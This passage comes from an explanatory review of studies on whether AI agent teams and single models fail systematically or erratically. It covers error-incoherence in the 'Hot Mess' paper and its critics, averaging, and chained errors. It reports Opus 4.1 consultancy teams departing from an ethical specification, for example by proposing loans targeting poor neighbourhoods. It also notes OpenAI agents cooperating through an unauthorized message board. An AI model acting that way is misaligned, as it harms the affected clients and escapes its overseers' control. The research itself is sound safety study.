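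Teams running Anthropic's Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on the specification with or without a team. GPT-5 mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format and did worse for the business than single agents. When Shen and colleagues scored the OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published specification, single agents and teams differed in only some scenarios, including the bank scenario. It isn't known whether OpenAI trains its models to follow that document.

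Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the design. The agents' instructions mattered more. They told some agents to ignore ethics and gave the rest ordinary instructions, and only consultancies whose agents all had the same kind of instructions were Pareto-optimal in the two scores.

Shen and colleagues wrote the tasks to contain a conflict between profit and the specification, so the results are weak evidence of how often teams depart from a specification in ordinary work. Part of the conflict came from the scoring, because the business judges marked a proposal down if it replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. An agent that refused was therefore bound to get a low business score. The study does show that a model that passes a safety test when working alone will not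 necessarily behave the same way in a team.

It also bears on Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that a group never opposes what all its members prefer. A copy of Opus 4.1 that read the bank's whole request would usually prefer the fairer loans, and copies don't have the differences in beliefs or values that lead to the impossibility results. Yet a team of copies proposed targeting poor neighbourhoods. No member went against its own preferences, because the agent that projected the bank's earnings never had to compare the two proposals. A copy's preferences depend on its context, and dividing the work gives each copy a different context.

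In these experiments the researchers assigned the agents their roles. But METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined an incident in which OpenAI agents cooperated through an unauthorized message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

### Systematic and scattered errors

Another question is whether a system that goes wrong does so in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of single models into two parts:

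error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent should order 100 parts. If it always orders 130, its average squared error is 900, all from bias. If it orders 70 half the time and 130 the other half, its average squared error is also 900, but all from variance.

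Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This differs from coherence as fitting one utility function. The agent that always orders 130 has an error-incoherence of zero, but it might be consistently pursuing a wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. This held even among attempts at the same question, although the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were at least as scattered as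 those of smaller models. The researchers concluded that when advanced AI fails at a long task, the failure may look more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The paper includes an earlier survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. However, the survey measured impressions, and people may judge a large company incoherent simply because it does many things.

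RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence is a share, so it doesn't measure how large the errors are. An agent that orders 99 parts half the time and 101 the other half has an error-incoherence of 1, although it is never more than one part off. He also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were no more scattered than smaller ones'. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the "Hot Mess" paper and the study of AI organizations, replied that the results on model size were mixed. He apologized for parts of a blog post about the paper and agreed that the measure describes only the makeup of the errors. He still thought it would be safer if a model's unintended goals varied from one attempt to the next.

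*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* also challenges the finding about longer reasoning. It points out that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, so the scatter might come from the questions rather than the models.

The post *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that the main cause is that a model loses track of the goal over a long task. One could test this by repeating the goal just before the model decides and checking whether the error disappears, but the post reports no such test. If the explanation is right, one agent loses track of its goal over a long task in much the same way as a team does when a task is divided, and repeating the constraint in every agent's instructions might help the team.

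### Whether more agents reduce the scatter

More agents can reduce scatter if they all do the same task and someone averages their answers. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to the same science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that averaging any number of answers does not change the average error on a question.

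If an agent's orders average 130, with a variance of 100, when the right number is 100, its average squared error is 900 + 100 = 1,000. Averaging 25 independent orders cuts the variance to 4 but leaves the 900 unchanged, for a total of 904. The orders are now very consistent but almost as wrong as before, which is why Fortuna and Bertalanič's 30 copies did so little better than one. Many actions also can't be averaged, such as sending an email to a customer.

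Dividing a task can add errors, because mistakes can build up when each agent works from the previous one's output. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares such a chain with a design that averages several agents' work. With four agents, the chain should accumulate twice as much error as the averaging design if the agents' mistakes are independent, and the same amount if their mistakes are identical. The paper reports a ratio of 1.77, which suggests that the mistakes in that test were mostly independent.

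Agents can also contradict each other even when each is consistent by itself. Suppose one agent puts the chance of a strike at 30%, and another, working on a different chapter of the same report, puts the chance of no strike at 80%. These add up to 110%, so a firm that bet on both numbers could lose money whether or not the strike happened. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, combined probabilities from four language models in 1,876 groups of related claims. The combined probabilities broke the rules of probability in 33% to 94% of the groups, depending on the type of claim, even when each part was consistent by itself.

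A simple program can repair inconsistent probabilities by finding the nearest consistent set, which here would be 25% and 75%, though these numbers may still be wrong. Asking another language model to combine the estimates did not solve the problem.

The gap that Shen and colleagues found with Opus 4.1 was mainly systematic, because the teams tended to depart from the specification in the same direction. The mishaps behind it, such as an ignored email or a careless approval, look more like accidents. They add up instead of cancelling out because the client's goal shapes every agent's instructions, while the constraint often reaches only a few agents. The Opus 4.5 teams' occasional very bad proposals look more like random variation. Someone who ran such a consultancy several times and compared the results would probably notice these proposals, but the comparison would not reveal a constraint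 that every run had dropped.
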